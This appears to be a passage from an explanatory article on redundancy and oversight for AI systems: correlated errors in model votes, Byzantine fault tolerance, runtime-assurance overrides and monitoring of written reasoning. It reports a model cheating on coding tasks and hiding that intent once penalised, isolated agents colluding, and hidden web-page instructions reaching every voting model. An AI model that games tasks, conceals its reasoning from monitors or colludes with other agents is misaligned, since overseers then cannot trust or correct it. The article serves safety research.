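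A later study of AI-written programs found evidence that partly conflicts with this. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The two results may be compatible, because Goel's team compared models of similar accuracy, while the programming study often paired a strong model with a weaker one. Strong models may avoid the common mistakes of weak ones and still share mistakes with each other.

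Choosing models from different companies does not reliably prevent them from making similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The test compared only a few models, so it is better evidence against relying on a difference in company than for any particular pairing.

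### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, the same rate as for three computers that each have a reliability of 0.9.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors are on questions that all three get wrong. These make up 5% of all questions, and the vote always fails on them. On the other 95%, each model is wrong with probability 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526, independently of the others. The majority is wrong with probability

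0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² − 2 × 0.0526³) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

The vote is still better than one model, but it has lost more than 40% of its benefit. By Goel and colleagues' measure, each pair of models in this example would score 0.47. Adding models hardly helps:

| Number of models | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
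| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to compare ways of organising nine AI workers. One arrangement divides them into three groups of three, and each group passes on only its majority verdict. If each worker independently errs 10% of the time, this raises the failure rate from 0.09% for a single vote of all nine to 0.23%, because a two-to-one group vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

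If two wrong models choose different answers, the vote has no majority and the failure is at least visible. But on Helm, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time.

Votes on real questions have given mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. According to the study, these shared errors made the vote less accurate. Giving weak models the same vote as the best one probably contributed too.

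*BioEVAL* (2026) reports a small gain on 359 bioengineering questions. The best group of five models scored 92.5%, and the best single model scored 90.0%. The researchers chose the group using the same questions, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

Comparing models in pairs cannot predict how a larger group will do. The table shows which of three models, A, B and C, are wrong on two sets of questions.

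| Question | Wrong in the first set | Wrong in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both sets, each model is wrong on two questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on one. But the majority is wrong on three questions in the first set and only one in the second. All three models are wrong on that one question, so no method of choosing among their answers could help.

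Chen found that all 67 models in a group failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, however, a few mistakes in the answer key or the grading would change the result noticeably.

### Programs written by AI

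Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance.

Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. The task was to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. The faulty programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost on a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

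Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 across every possible trio. This overstates the usual benefit because one program failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting compensates well for one very bad program, but it did little against the shared mistake.

Nogueira and colleagues tested programs written by 12 models for 224 problems in five programming languages. Combining three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, 43% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. That share was 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests its programs failed.

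### Byzantine fault tolerance for AI

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI systems in parallel and acting only when enough of them agree. The idea is most attractive as a defence against deception. Developers cannot yet be sure that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well afterwards. The design does not have to recognise a deceptive model, because a Byzantine fault can take any form. By the 3m + 1 rule, four models can tolerate one. If an action needs approval from three of them, no single model can carry out a dangerous one.

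The proposal is to use isolated models with different designs, hardware and training data, which would make shared failures less likely. One could be a simple rule-based program, like the Shuttle's separately written backup. Each model would vote for an action from a short list, such as "brake" or "continue", so that the votes are easy to compare.

The guarantee holds only if no more than one of the four models is faulty at a time. If each model wrongly approves a dangerous action 10% of the time and the errors are independent, three or more models approve it 0.37% of the time. If half of each model's errors are common to all four, the rate is 5.1%, nearly 14 times as high. deVadoss and Artzt warn that models with a shared bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision".

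Voting requires identical inputs, which create another common cause of failure. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, all four models read it. Running AI agents separately also does not ensure that they act independently. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and worked together.

The vote also treats the majority's answer as the right one. In one of the proposal's examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person. The car drives on, which is correct if the fifth module is faulty, but if the other four share a mistake, the car hits someone. Braking whenever any module detects a person would be safer in that case, but one broken module could then keep stopping the car.

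Comparing outputs is difficult too, even with a short list of actions. If braking, swerving left and swerving right would all avoid an obstacle, four healthy modules might split their votes so that no action gets three. For a long plan or a computer program, the models would have to vote on a summary or a label such as "safe". They could then unanimously approve an output with a flaw that the summary or label doesn't reflect.

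Tests of the approach with language models have had mixed results. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents tried to settle on a number by exchanging messages, and one disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Larger groups had trouble agreeing even without one. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), agents solving school mathematics problems coped with as many as six malicious members out of seven.

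That second result is consistent with the 3m + 1 rule, because an agent that can solve the problem itself can reject a false answer, however many others repeat it. A Shuttle computer could not work out what a sensor had sent to another computer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which adapts classical agreement methods to language models, also covers only tasks whose answers can be verified. The proposal is therefore most convincing for simple decisions with checkable answers, and less so for the open-ended work in which a deceptive model would be hardest to detect.

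### A simple rule that overrides a complex system

In runtime assurance, a complex controller runs the system until it reaches a stated limit, when a simpler and better-tested controller takes over. This does not require several complex systems to fail independently. *GURU* (2026) traces this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to restrict what the complex controller can do without having to prove that it is always right.

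The limit has to leave enough room for the backup to work. Suppose an AI system is driving a robot towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and the brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

If the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to react, the robot travels another two metres before it starts to brake, so the backup must take over at least 12 metres from the wall. At 20 metres per second, that distance rises to 44 metres. These calculations are easy to check, however complicated the AI system is.

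The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a well-tested system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an emergency climb and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not acted by the last safe moment, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control. In 2016, it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness. The same rule could also override an AI pilot.

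An override can also cause an accident if its data is wrong, as the A330's stall protection did on Qantas 72. The monitor therefore needs reliable sensors, preferably including some that the complex controller doesn't use.

It also needs a limit that engineers can state and measure. A rule that no thruster burn may exceed 100 milliseconds would block the probe's faulty command of 296 milliseconds, but it would allow a command of 90 when the right answer was 40. It is hard to state a limit for a misleading summary or bad medical advice.

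*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) tries to fill this gap for AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. A fixed gate blocks each change until a group of AI judges approves it. The gate can enforce the voting rule strictly, but the judges' assessments are still probabilistic, according to the paper. If the judges make the same mistake and approve a bad change, the gate will let it through.

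For a machine with clear physical limits, runtime assurance is a better first defence than voting. For example, it stops a robot before it hits a wall, even if every AI model on board makes the same mistake. Voting can still help choose a good action within those limits.

### Reading the recorded reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and agents leave records of the commands they run. A person or another model reading both may discover a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. They may also learn why the agent chose the plan, which a vote or an override cannot show.

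At about four bytes per token, 5,000 tokens of a model's written reasoning take up 20 kilobytes, while the last layer's activations for the same text would take about 41 megabytes in Llama 3.1-8B. But the text may omit something that affected the answer, or include reasons that had little to do with it, so it is not a full log of the calculation.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its intentions. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that reading a model's reasoning exposed much more cheating on programming tasks than watching its actions alone. When they penalised the model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to conceal the intention and often continued to cheat. Developers who want the reasoning to remain useful for monitoring therefore have to be careful about training a model to make it look good.

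A record of an agent's actions is harder to falsify than what the agent writes about its plans, provided that a separate computer keeps the record. Such a record shows whether the agent deleted a file, for example. But it shows this only after the file is gone, unless the computer holds each command until it has been checked.

Shared errors also matter when the reader is another AI model. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated less accurate models because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A monitor may do better if given a different task, such as looking for attempts to bypass a restriction, because it does not have to solve the original problem. deVadoss and Artzt object that a single monitor is also a single point of failure, which is a good reason to keep a simple override as a backup.

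A language model that needs several seconds to check a page of reasoning could not supervise Ingenuity's 500 corrections a second, but it could check the plan for an engine burn scheduled for the next day.
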